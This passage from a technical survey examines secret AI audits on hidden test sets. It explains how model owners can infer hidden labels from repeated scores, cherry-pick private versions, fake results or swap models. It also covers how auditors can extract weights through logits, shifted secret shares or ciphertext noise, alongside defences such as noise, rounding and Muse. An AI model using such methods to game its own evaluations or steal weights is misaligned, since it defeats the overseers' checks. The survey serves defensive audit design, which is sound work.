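Totals can be enough to show that a problem exists. Zaccour and colleagues cite a 2021 investigation by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights into an algorithm for detecting childcare benefits fraud. The investigators had only counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each group, but their analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings.

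But the counts don't show why a model fails. Zaccour and colleagues conclude that such figures should complement access to individual records, not replace it, because auditors need the records to study the causes of bias. In the loan example, an auditor could not tell whether the eight wrongly refused applicants in group 1 had anything else in common, such as a short credit history.

Auditors also use models' errors to find faults in their tests. When several strong models give the same "wrong" answer, the answer key may be wrong. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that total scores hide bad questions, contamination and shortcuts that let a model answer correctly without the intended ability. It recommends publishing the questions and responses wherever possible, but doing so would reveal an auditor's secret test.

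Outsiders know even less than the auditor. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) calls results on a private benchmark "information-free in a vacuum", because nobody else knows what the questions measure. It suggests publishing a fingerprint of the dataset and proofs of some of its properties.

As a compromise, the parties could agree to reveal a small random sample of the predictions, with neither side controlling the selection. If the auditor reads 20 predictions and finds no faulty questions or marking errors, it can be 95 per cent confident that such faults affect less than about 14 per cent of the test. With 100 predictions, the limit falls to about 3 per cent, but the owner has to reveal five times as many.

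## What repeated scores reveal about a hidden test set

If an audit reveals only the total score, the model owner learns very little about the test items. But owners keep releasing new versions, and an auditor may want to test each one on the same items so that the scores are comparable. The owner can then learn a little more from each score about items it has never read. Researchers have mostly studied this problem in machine-learning competitions, where the questions are public and only the correct answers are secret.

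### Guessing labels from a leaderboard

Kaggle, a company that hosts such competitions, lets participants submit lists of answers repeatedly. It scores each list on some of the hidden labels and ranks the participants on a public leaderboard. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to climb this leaderboard without looking at the questions. For yes-or-no labels, the participant submits k lists of random answers, keeps those that score at least 50 per cent, and takes a majority vote among them on every question.

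With 4,000 labels, random lists typically score within about 0.8 percentage points of 50 per cent. Those that score above 50 per cent average about 50.6 per cent, so each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given label, and the vote combines these small advantages. Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability 2/3, the final list beats 50 per cent by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of random lists and n is the number of labels. By a rough calculation, the expected gain is 0.23 × √(k/n), so 1,000 random lists would produce a score of about 61 per cent. The final list still scored about 50 per cent on 8,000 other labels that the leaderboard did not use, because the participant had learned nothing about the task itself.

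Choosing the lists of answers deliberately reveals the labels much faster than choosing them at random. If a participant changes one answer and the number of correct answers rises by one, the new answer is right. For a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 scores are enough to find every label this way, whereas 1,000 random lists would recover only about 71 per cent of the labels correctly.

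### Recovering labels from log-loss scores

Some competitions ask for probabilities and score them by log-loss. If pᵢ is the probability that a participant gave to the correct answer to question i, the log-loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A participant can choose the probabilities so that every combination of labels gives a different loss. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do this with prime numbers. For five yes-or-no questions, the participant assigns the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, one to each question, and gives "yes" the probabilities 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12. From the loss, the participant can calculate the product of the probabilities given to the correct answers. Multiplying this product by 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12 gives the product of the primes assigned to the questions whose answer is "yes". If the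 result is 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11, the answers to the second, third and fifth questions are "yes" and the others are "no".

One score with unlimited precision would reveal any number of labels. Real scores have a limited number of digits, but *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) showed that a similar method works in practice. In a competition on cervical cancer screening, Whitehill worked out the labels of all 512 test images in 98 rounds, mostly six at a time. Whitehill got a perfect score and placed fourth out of 848 in the first stage without training a model, but fell to 225th when the organisers calculated the final ranking on a larger test set.

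Aggarwal and colleagues also give methods that recover every label even when each score is wrong by up to a known amount. An auditor should therefore publish the number of correct answers instead of the average log-loss. Publishing a detailed curve is also risky. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) cites a finding that an attacker with some prior knowledge can reconstruct a test set from its exact ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

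### When the questions are hidden too

In a secret audit, the owner doesn't know the questions, so it has to submit a model rather than a list of answers. But by choosing the model, it also chooses which statistic of the test items the score reveals.

Suppose the owner has two versions of a model that are identical except that the second leaves every French question blank. If the number of correct answers falls from 700 to 688, the test contains 12 French questions that the first version answers correctly. The difference between two scores is the number of items that only one model gets right, minus the number that only the other gets right. The owner controls what this difference measures by choosing where the models disagree. Secure inference doesn't prevent this, because the score is the output that both parties agreed to reveal.

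The owner can describe items in this way but cannot point to "question 17". Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) emphasise in *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* that statistical databases have the same restriction, and that an attacker who already knows enough about the records can still learn secrets about particular ones. In an audit, the danger is greatest if the owner has a list of possible questions, such as an older edition of the test. It could then use the scores to work out which ones the auditor is using. Without such a list, it would mostly learn general traits, such as the mix of subjects or how often the answer is B.

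The closest real example is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles with coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition in which entrants' programs ran on 100 hidden puzzles, on a machine without internet access. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the organisers used the same 100 puzzles in four competitions and released an estimated 10,000 scores. It warns that participants could work out characteristics of the puzzles from how changes to their programs affected the scores, but it doesn't measure how much anyone gained. The top score in 2024 was 55.5 per cent, so even the best entrant lacked many of the answers.

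### How many scores an owner would need

A simple count gives a lower limit. An exact accuracy score on 1,000 items has 1,001 possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 1,001, or about 10 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 1,000 yes-or-no questions, so an owner who knows the questions needs k scores with

1,001ᵏ ≥ 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

To recover every answer on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, the owner needs at least 101 scores, however it chooses its models. With four equally likely options per question, it needs at least 201. It would usually need more, because most scores are partly predictable. Random answers to the yes-or-no questions, for example, nearly always get between 450 and 550 right, so such a score gives only about 6 bits of information.

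The wording of hidden questions contains far more information than their labels. If each question contains 200 bits, which is probably low for a few sentences, the owner would need at least 20,000 exact scores to reconstruct all 1,000 questions.

Separate subject scores reveal more than a single total score. For a test the size of MMLU, the total carries at most 14 bits of information, but exact scores for all 57 subjects together can carry about 450.

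The limit applies only to recovering the whole test set. One bit is enough to reveal a single label. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that a short output does not by itself protect individual records.

### Dinur and Nissim's reconstruction theorem

Scores have to be quite inaccurate to reveal less about the test set. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) studies a database of n secret bits. An attacker can ask how many records in any chosen group contain a 1, and the database answers with some error.

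Cohen and colleagues explain the two main results. First, if every answer is off by at most 5 per cent of n, an attacker who asks about every possible group can recover at least 80 per cent of the bits, because any guess with more than 20 per cent of the bits wrong would give a clearly wrong total for at least one group. This attack is impractical because 1,000 records form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups. Second, if the errors are well below √n, the attacker can recover nearly all the bits from a number of random groups proportional to n, using linear programming, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many constraints. *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice* (2018) reports experiments with up to 2,950 queries, in which a laptop solved every such problem in under 4 seconds.

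For 1,000 test items, √n is about 32 items, or 3.2 percentage points. Score errors much larger than this would defeat this particular attack, but much smaller ones would not stop an owner who knows the candidate questions and can collect thousands of scores. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so 3 points is only a rough guide.

An auditor who releases fewer scores can add less noise. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) describes Dinur and Nissim's finding that noise proportional to √t is enough to protect t answers. Releasing ten scores therefore requires only about a tenth of the noise needed for a thousand.

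*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) notes that many different databases may fit the same published statistics, which limits what an attacker can conclude. But preventing reconstruction isn't enough to protect every item. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a database that answers every query from a random half of its records. An attacker can't recover the other half, but may learn everything about the half in use.

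### Testing many versions in private

The simplest defence is to allow one run per model, after the owner has committed to its weights. The owner could still submit many slightly different models, so an auditor should limit these too, as experience with a real leaderboard shows.

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking users to choose between two anonymous answers to a prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for vision models.

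Choosing the best of many scores raises the published result even if every version is equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The difference was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

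The size of the effect with more versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one part of their paper, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. They disclose that most of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

The same effect would occur in a secret audit. Suppose 27 models would each get 70 per cent right on an unlimited supply of questions and make independent mistakes. On a test of 1,000 questions, their highest score would average about 73 per cent. Versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

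Chatbot Arena also gives companies the prompts. Singh and colleagues raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent by testing three versions instead of one. Secure inference would keep the prompts hidden but would not stop a model owner from publishing only its best score. Singh and colleagues recommend a public limit on how many versions a company can test at a time, such as three, and a ban on withdrawing scores. The parties to an audit could agree beforehand to publish the result of every completed run.

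### Rounding and the Ladder rule

Rounding reduces the information in each score. Rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points, a score has 21 possible values and carries at most 4.4 bits, which raises the minimum for 1,000 yes-or-no labels from 101 scores to 228. But one item can still change the rounded score when the exact score is near a rounding boundary. When Blum and Hardt rounded scores to about 1.6 percentage points in their experiment with 4,000 labels, the random-submission attack still worked. Kaggle's usual rounding, to five decimal places, makes almost no difference.

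Their solution, the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. Random lists soon stop producing improvements, so the attacker can no longer tell which were slightly better than average.

The rule also reduces the total information released. With a margin of 5 points, a participant can improve at most about 20 times. By the formula in Blum and Hardt's proof, the results of 1,000 submissions carry at most about 360 bits, compared with nearly 10,000 bits that 1,000 exact scores on a 1,000-item test could carry. In theory, the error in the best score grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow with the square root of the number of submissions. When Blum and Hardt applied a version of the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real competition,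 it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle.

A participant with several accounts can get around some of this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. An auditor would therefore have to treat related companies as one owner.

The Ladder is also a poor fit for a safety audit. If a new model does worse than its predecessor, the rule repeats the predecessor's score, even though the auditor may need to report the decline. The auditor could see the actual score and show the owner only the Ladder's output, but then it could not publish the actual score.

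If the auditor only needs to know whether a model meets a fixed standard, a pass-or-fail result avoids both problems. Dwork and colleagues show how to calculate the benefit of limiting answers in this way. Suppose a test has 1,000 items drawn at random from a much larger pool. For a model chosen without any earlier scores, a worst-case formula guarantees with 95 per cent confidence that the test score is within 4.3 points of the model's score on the whole pool. If the owner has already seen one exact score, the margin widens to 7.3 points, because the new model might depend on which of 1,001 possible results the owner saw. After ten exact scores, the margin is 19 points. After ten pass-or-fail results, which have 1,024 possible combinations, it is only 7.3 points.

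Dwork and colleagues also propose a method that could use a public practice set alongside the secret one. If a model's scores on the two sets are close, the owner learns only that they agree. Otherwise, the owner receives a score with noise added. A large gap would suggest that the owner had trained the model on the practice questions.

### Adding noise to the score

Differential privacy formally limits how much an output can depend on any one item in the data. A scoring method is ε-differentially private if, for any two test sets that differ in a single item, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. A smaller ε means more privacy.

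One item can change an accuracy score by at most 1/n. To satisfy the definition, the auditor can add random noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off evenly on both sides, with scale

1 / (εn).

For n = 1,000 and ε = 1, the noise scale is 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points, so the published score is within 0.3 points of the exact one 95 per cent of the time. This error is small compared with the margin of about 3 points that comes from testing only 1,000 questions. The score cannot change the owner's odds about any single item by more than a factor of 2.7. If the owner initially thought the test was equally likely to contain one question or another, it could become at most 73 per cent sure which one the test contained.

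The values of ε add up over repeated runs. After ten runs with ε = 1, the total is 10, and the odds could change by a factor of about 22,000. To keep the total at 1, the auditor has to divide it among the runs, as *Classification with Partially Private Features* (2023) does when it publishes the accuracy of a series of classifiers.

| Runs on the same 1,000 items | ε per run | Noise scale | 95% of scores are within |
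|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 point | 3 points |
| 100 | 0.01 | 10 points | 30 points |

Ten runs are therefore practical, but a hundred would require so much noise that the scores would be useless. A slightly weaker definition, which allows a tiny probability that the guarantee fails, lets the noise grow with only the square root of the number of runs. If the auditor accepts a one-in-a-million chance of failure and uses normally distributed noise, 100 runs require a margin of about 10 points instead of 30. Using more items also reduces the noise, which is inversely proportional to n.

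This protection covers single items but not traits that many items share. In the earlier example, the 12 French questions changed the score by 1.2 points, a change that noise with a scale of 0.1 would not hide. An owner could still learn which subjects are common in the test and train its model on them.

The auditor can add the noise before it publishes a score, but it could then choose noise that favours or harms a particular company. The parties could instead generate the noise inside the protocol. *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers* (2022) builds the noise from small contributions by many participants. With only two parties, the owner could subtract its own contribution, so the parties would need a protocol in which neither learns any part of the noise.

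New questions offer stronger protection than noise because old scores reveal little about them. Whitehill recommends judging contestants only on examples that never contributed to an earlier score. The organisers of ARC-AGI now follow a similar rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes one set of 120 puzzles for scores during the competition and another 120 for the final result. In their 2026 pilot, Trask and colleagues used reserve prompts that no model had processed before. The drawback is that somebody has to keep writing new questions of similar difficulty.

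### What the size and length of a run reveal

Even an owner that never sees a score learns how many items it processes, how long each prompt is and, unless the parties fix the output length beforehand, how many tokens the model generates. The number of items reveals little, and the auditor can disguise it by adding dummy questions, though each takes as much work as a real one.

Lengths reveal more if the owner has a list of possible questions. The owner can run these on its unencrypted copy of the model and compare the prompt and answer lengths with those in the audit. Many questions have the same length, but the combination of prompt length and a long answer's length may be rare. If the auditor keeps the items in the same order, the owner can also combine what it observes about each item across several audits. Shuffling the items before every run makes this harder.

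Some faster protocols reveal more. *CipherPrune* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) removes unimportant tokens as the text passes through a transformer's layers. This made inference about 6 times faster for 128-token inputs and 11 times faster for 512-token inputs. The protocol hides which tokens it removes, but both parties learn how many. Zhang and colleagues argue that revealing this number doesn't compromise the input.

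Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) disagree in *SecDTD*. When a fixed importance threshold decides which tokens to remove, the same input always loses the same number of tokens, and they warn that this pattern can serve as a "fingerprint". They don't demonstrate an attack, but an audit would be an easy target because the owner knows the weights and the threshold. The owner could calculate the fingerprint of every question on its list and look for matches.

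Their own system always removes half of the remaining tokens, so the number removed depends only on the length of the input. It was up to 4.47 times faster than the same protocols without token removal. But both methods change the model's computation, which is a drawback for an audit.

Padding hides the length of a prompt, but it can add a lot of running time and network traffic. Zhang and colleagues report that a small GPT-2 model run with BOLT needs about 10 minutes and over 60 GB of traffic for 128 tokens, compared with about an hour and over 200 GB for 512. At these rates, a test with 900 questions of 128 tokens and 100 of 512 would take about 250 hours without padding and 1,000 hours if the auditor padded every question to 512 tokens.

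Padding questions to a few standard lengths is a reasonable compromise. If most questions have between 60 and 128 tokens and the rest have between 300 and 512, the auditor can pad the short ones to 128 and the long ones to 512. The test would still take about 250 hours, and the owner would learn only whether each question was short or long.

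## What a dishonest auditor can learn about the model

The weights are at risk in an audit too. An auditor trying to copy the model can study its answers, break the rules of the protocol, or read the noise in the ciphertexts it decrypts. The auditor also learns whatever both parties must know to run the protocol. Few researchers consider these risks together. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Models to Services* that work on cryptographic inference assumes a curious provider, while work on model stealing assumes a malicious user and treats the provider as the victim.

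### Extracting weights from a classifier's answers

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) showed that exact outputs can reveal a ReLU network's weights almost perfectly. The output of such a network follows straight lines that bend wherever the input to a ReLU crosses zero. Suppose a tiny model computes 5 × ReLU(3x + 4y − 6). At the bend, the slope along x changes by 15 and the slope along y by 20, so the attacker learns that the weights on x and y are in the ratio 3 to 4. The attacker works out the first layer from many such bends, removes its effect, and repeats the attack on the next layer.

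The attack took about 3 million queries and under an hour on a network with 100,480 parameters that classifies MNIST digits. The largest error in any weight was about a billionth. The attacker had to know the architecture, be able to choose any input and see the raw output in 64-bit precision. Secure inference usually works at lower precision, which should make the bends harder to locate.

If the attacker sees only the label, such as "7", it needs far more queries. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, extracted networks with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each by tracing the boundaries between labels, which also bend. They needed about 5.3 billion queries for four hidden layers and 106 billion for six. The copies matched the originals' labels on at least 98 per cent of 100,000 inputs, but these were random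 numbers, not pictures.

At Gazelle's speed of 0.03 seconds per MNIST image, 3 million queries would take about 25 hours and 5.3 billion about five years. Deeper networks may be even harder to extract. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) finds that a single neuron that is almost always active can block the attack, and that observing it in its inactive state becomes exponentially harder with depth. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up label-only extraction by several orders of magnitude and applies it to LeNet-5, a small image network. The speedup reduces the attacker's own computation but not the number of queries.

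### What a language model's scores give away

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, before it chooses one. It computes these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of hidden values by its last layer of weights. Suppose there are two hidden values, h₁ and h₂, and three tokens with scores h₁, h₂ and h₁ + h₂. The third score is always the sum of the first two, so an attacker who collects enough score lists will notice that they vary in only two independent ways and that the model must have two hidden values. The attacker can also recover the last layer's weights, but can't distinguish them from other weights that would produce the same scores from different hidden values.

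With this method, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20. The models had 1,024 and 2,048 hidden values, respectively. The researchers also found the number of hidden values in gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that extracting its last layer would cost under $2,000. The attack worked on interfaces that revealed full scores or let users adjust them. The paper reports that OpenAI and Google added defences after the researchers told them about the attack.

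An auditor may be able to run the test honestly, without unusual prompts, and extract the layer afterwards. Llama-3-8B has 4,096 hidden values, so a little over 4,096 full score lists could be enough, and a test the size of MMLU would produce 14,042. Fully encrypted systems are especially exposed if the auditor decrypts the scores and chooses each token itself. The parties can prevent this by choosing the token inside the protocol.

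Alternatively, the owner can change the scores slightly, as *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes. This is less suitable for an audit because it can alter the answer when two options are nearly tied.

The form of the output limits what the auditor can learn from the answers. The table assumes 14,042 questions with four options each and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

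| What the auditor receives | Most it can contain |
|---|---|
| Scores for every token | 1.8 billion numbers |
| One letter per question | 28,084 bits, or 3.5 kilobytes |
| Only the total score | 14 bits |

An 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the letters or the total could reveal at most a tiny part of it.

Copying a model's behaviour takes fewer queries than recovering its weights. *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) compares earlier attacks and finds that some methods that train a substitute on the model's answers need less than one query per parameter, while recovering the weights directly takes roughly 10 to 200. Free-text answers are useful for training a substitute, but 385 answers of 300 tokens each contain only 115,500 tokens, and any customer can collect far more if the model is sold commercially.

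A fixed audit set helps because weight-recovery attacks choose each query based on earlier answers, for example to locate a bend in the model's output. An auditor that has to commit to all its items before the first answer can't do this. It could still prepare strange items in advance, and the owner cannot inspect them. BumbleBee, for example, represents each token as a list of zeros with a single 1, but a dishonest auditor could enter 0.4 and 0.6 in two positions instead. This would let it vary the input continuously, so the protocol would also have to check that the lists are valid.

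### How a malicious auditor can switch off ReLU

In protocols such as Delphi, the parties hold shares of every value between layers. *Muse* (Lehmkuhl, Mishra et al., 2021) showed that a malicious client can use its shares to extract the weights.

Suppose a hidden value is −3, stored as 97 modulo 100, and the auditor's share is 55 and the owner's is 42. ReLU should turn the value into 0. The auditor secretly adds 20 to its share, which makes the hidden value 17, and ReLU leaves that unchanged. If the new shares are 60 for the auditor and 57 for the owner, the auditor subtracts 20 from its share to get 40. The shares now add up to 97, or −3 again, so ReLU has had no effect. The owner doesn't notice because its shares look random either way.

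Without ReLU, the network is linear, and the auditor can find the weights by solving linear equations. The auditor can also change a value in the middle of the network. If it adds 1 to a hidden value just before the last layer and the output rises by 2, the weight between them is 2.

Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that their attack needs 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only a model's answers, which was Carlini and colleagues' 2020 attack. According to Chen and Fan, the Lehmkuhl attack needs one query per parameter for a model with a single output, and proportionally fewer for a model with more. The next table applies this rate to networks from the 2020 paper.

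| Layer sizes | Parameters, and queries at one each | Queries using answers only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 602,000 | 24 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2.97 million | 30 |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 371,000 | 92 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 65,536 | 312 |

The highest and lowest ratios match the range of 24 to 312 in the slides for the conference talk. In those slides, Lehmkuhl and colleagues also say they tested networks 100 times deeper and with 60 times as many parameters, but Chen and Fan list a maximum depth of only 10 layers for the same attack. Both groups report that the attack reaches deeper networks than the 2020 attack and recovers the weights exactly.

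This attack needs the model's scores, but Chen and Fan designed one that needs only labels. The attacker first finds a point where two labels are tied. Suppose a hidden value there is −3. ReLU turns it into 0, and still does if the attacker adds 1 or 2. When the attacker adds slightly more than 3, the output of ReLU becomes positive and breaks the tie, so the attacker learns that the value was −3. Once the attacker has the values before and after a linear layer, it can solve for that layer's weights.

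Extracting the parameters of ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, took fewer than 50 queries per parameter on average, with an average error below 0.03 per cent. The network has about 11 million parameters, so a full extraction could take about 550 million runs, which would last about 17 years even at one run per second.

The slides list Gazelle, MiniONN, SecureML, Delphi and CrypTFlow2 among the vulnerable protocols. BumbleBee also gives the auditor shares between layers, and its GELU returns almost exactly its input for values above 3, so an auditor could probably avoid its nonlinearity in the same way. Softmax and layer normalisation would need a different method, and none of these papers demonstrates the attack on a transformer.

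The number of runs also limits how much an attacker can learn. Once the attacker knows the last layer of Llama-3-8B, each new list of scores contains at most 4,096 independent numbers. The scores from 14,042 questions could therefore reveal at most about 58 million further weights, under 1 per cent of the model. If the attacker saw only labels and needed 50 queries per parameter, the same questions would reveal about 280 weights.

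Dealer-based systems such as Sigma have similar weaknesses. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) warns that a party can add errors to its shares to bias the result, or to make the run fail only for certain hidden values, so that a failure leaks information about those values. A hacker who controls the operating system or GPU driver on the auditor's machine could do the same, even if the auditor is honest.

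With fully encrypted inference, the auditor receives no shares between layers, so it cannot shift them. The auditor could still send a malformed ciphertext, which the owner would have to guard against separately.

### Reading the weights from ciphertext noise

An auditor can follow every rule and still learn about the weights from the noise in a ciphertext. Suppose it encrypts the number 3 with a noise of 2, and the owner multiplies the ciphertext by a weight of 4. The hidden number becomes 12 and the noise becomes 8. The owner then adds a random mask of 70 to the hidden number, so the auditor decrypts 82 and cannot work out the 12. But the noise is still 8, and since the auditor chose the original noise of 2, it knows that the weight is 4.

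Protocols therefore need circuit privacy, which means that the returned ciphertext reveals only the agreed result of the computation, even to the holder of the key. BumbleBee uses noise flooding and a method for safely turning ciphertexts into shares. In the example, the owner could add random noise of up to a billion. The auditor might then find a noise of 734,205,118, which would be almost equally likely whether the weight was 3 or 5.

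The ciphertext generally has to be larger to fit the extra noise. In CKKS, noise counts as rounding error, so flooding also reduces accuracy unless the parties keep more digits.

CKKS has another weakness that threatens the auditor rather than the owner. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed in 2021 that somebody who sees both a ciphertext and its exact decrypted result can recover the secret key. In a simplified version, a ciphertext consists of two numbers, a and b, with

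b = a · s + m + e,

where s is the key, m the hidden number and e the noise. Decryption returns m + e. If a is 7, b is 62 and the decrypted result is 41, then 7s = 21 and the key is 3. Exact schemes remove the noise when they decrypt, so the result does not give this equation. An auditor who uses CKKS should therefore not show the owner raw decrypted scores. It can publish the number of correct answers, or add enough noise to the scores first.

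### What the protocol makes public

Like most such protocols, *SIMC 2.0* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022) assumes that both parties know the model's architecture. The auditor also needs to know the number format, because its computer runs half the protocol. The ranges of any polynomial approximations show roughly how large the model's internal values become.

Some of this may be valuable to a competitor. The hidden dimension of a commercial language model was worth extracting in 2024 because its owner had not published it. For a new model, the audit could also reveal the number of experts per layer or an unusual type of attention.

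However, hiding the architecture does little to protect the weights of a small network. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recovered both the architecture and the weights of ReLU networks from their raw outputs in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess the size of a layer and try to extract the next one. If the layer has 16 neurons and they guess 18, the weights they recover for the next layer end in two zeros, which shows that the guess was two too high. The method has not been shown to work on transformers, so the owner of a large language model may still have good reason to keep its architecture secret.

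### Muse, SIMC and the cost of catching a cheat

Lehmkuhl and colleagues also designed a protocol, called Muse, that stops the auditor from shifting its shares. The owner picks a secret number, α, and the parties hold shares of both x and αx for each protected value x, so they can check that the two still match. Suppose they compute modulo the prime 101, α is 7 and x is 12, so αx is 84. If the auditor adds 5 to its share of x, the hidden value becomes 17. The check then fails because αx should be 7 × 17, which is 18 modulo 101, but the parties still hold shares of 84. To pass, the auditor would have to add 35 to its share of αx, but it doesn't know α and has only about a 1 in 100 chance of guessing correctly. With the 44-bit numbers in *SIMC 2.0*, the chance is about 1 in 18 trillion.

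For ReLU, Muse gives the auditor the labels for a garbled circuit only if the auditor's shares pass a check. Muse's online phase is 1.7 to 2.2 times slower than that of a similar semi-honest protocol and needs 1.4 times as much traffic. Preparation is the larger problem because, according to the slides, it needs about 20 times as much traffic as Delphi's.

*SIMC* reduced Muse's traffic by a factor of 23 to 29 and ran up to 11.4 times faster, mainly because of a new protocol for ReLU. Xu, Han and colleagues then shrank the garbled circuit so that it finds only the sign of a number, and they moved the multiplication outside it. They also removed most of the rotations from the encrypted linear layers. Their results for one CIFAR-10 image on a local network are:

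| Network | SIMC | SIMC 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 72 s, 5.8 GB | 35 s, 4.1 GB |
| ResNet-50 | 435 s, 29.5 GB | 111 s, 21.0 GB |
| ResNet-101 | 802 s, 46.1 GB | 187 s, 31.9 GB |

At these rates, SIMC 2.0 would take about 13 days and transfer about 210 terabytes to audit ResNet-50 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It transfers 9.21 kilobytes for each ReLU, about 22 times as much as CrypTFlow2, although SIMC 2.0 uses longer numbers.

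These protocols protect the owner from a malicious auditor, but they assume the owner is semi-honest. They were also built for image networks. For transformers, *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) provides malicious security and reports online speeds similar to or better than those of BOLT and BumbleBee, but its protocol needs three parties.

A security proof also applies only to a complete implementation. The published code, mc2-project's *Muse*, comes with a warning that several components needed for full security are unfinished, although this does not affect the measured speeds. An owner should have the code reviewed before entering real weights.

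### Which leaks matter under a contract

Lehmkuhl and colleagues were considering a service with many anonymous clients. A regulated auditor is easier to hold to account, since it could lose its licence or be sued for stealing a model. But these penalties are a weak deterrent if nobody can detect the theft, and a semi-honest protocol gives the owner no sign that the auditor has shifted its shares.

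The parties could make cheating detectable without the full overhead of malicious security. Before the audit, the auditor would commit to its test items and the random numbers it will use, and both sides would keep a record of the messages. If the owner became suspicious, an independent reviewer could rerun the auditor's side with the committed values and check that it produces the recorded messages. This would discourage the auditor from stealing information about the model, though it could not undo a theft. The reviewer would see the test items, so both parties would have to trust it with them.

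Revealing only the total score uses fewer resources and limits in advance how much a dishonest auditor can learn. An auditor who tampers with its shares might make the final number contain something other than the score, such as part of a weight, but a 64-bit number can reveal at most 64 bits. The owner should also insist on a limited number of runs, since each run gives a dishonest auditor another number.

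Noise flooding should be compulsory regardless of the contract's terms. Without it, an honest auditor's stored records could contain information about the weights, and a hacker who stole the records and the key could later extract that information.

For a company with an unreleased model, the architecture may be the most serious disclosure, because even an honest auditor learns it in every run. Dummy layers can hide part of the architecture but slow the run, so the owner has to rely mainly on a confidentiality agreement and on limiting which of the auditor's staff can see the model's description.

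## What a dishonest model owner can fake or learn

Secure inference hides the test items from the model owner, but it doesn't show the auditor that the audited model is the one customers use. A dishonest owner can run the audit on a different model, falsify the computation, or send malformed messages that let the owner learn something about a test item. A defence against one of these attacks often doesn't stop the others.

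### Three ways to cheat

A dishonest owner can follow the protocol perfectly while entering a different model from the one it sells, such as a larger or more cautious one. Even full malicious security doesn't prevent this, because each party chooses its own input.

An owner who enters the right model can still falsify the result. In the earlier example of hidden marking, the auditor's share of the total was 67 and the owner's was 35, which add up to 2 modulo 100, so the model had 2 correct answers. If the owner sends 36 instead, the auditor gets 3, and the owner can do this without knowing any of the questions. Raising the score is much harder when the auditor sees every answer, because an owner who can't read the questions doesn't know the right answers. The owner can still cause random errors, which would help in a test for dangerous abilities, where a lower score is better.

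Malformed messages threaten the secrecy of the test items, not the accuracy of the score. An owner may be able to send a message that causes an error on the auditor's machine only if some hidden value is negative. If the auditor then stops the run, the owner learns the sign of that value. Cryptographers call this a selective failure. The auditor can limit the leak to at most one bit by continuing with dummy values and reporting the failure only at the end. Stopping immediately can leak more, because the owner also sees when the run stopped. In a run with 1,100 rounds of messages, roughly the number implied by the projection for BERT-base, the stopping point alone could reveal about 10 bits. Each repeat of a failed run on the same items gives the owner another chance to learn something about them.

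*Conan* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) points out that an owner who deviates from the Delphi, CrypTFlow2 or Cheetah protocol can learn the client's inputs and still deliver the correct result. An auditor who runs one of these protocols with an owner it distrusts could therefore reveal the whole test set without noticing.

### Arc: tying the audit to a committed model

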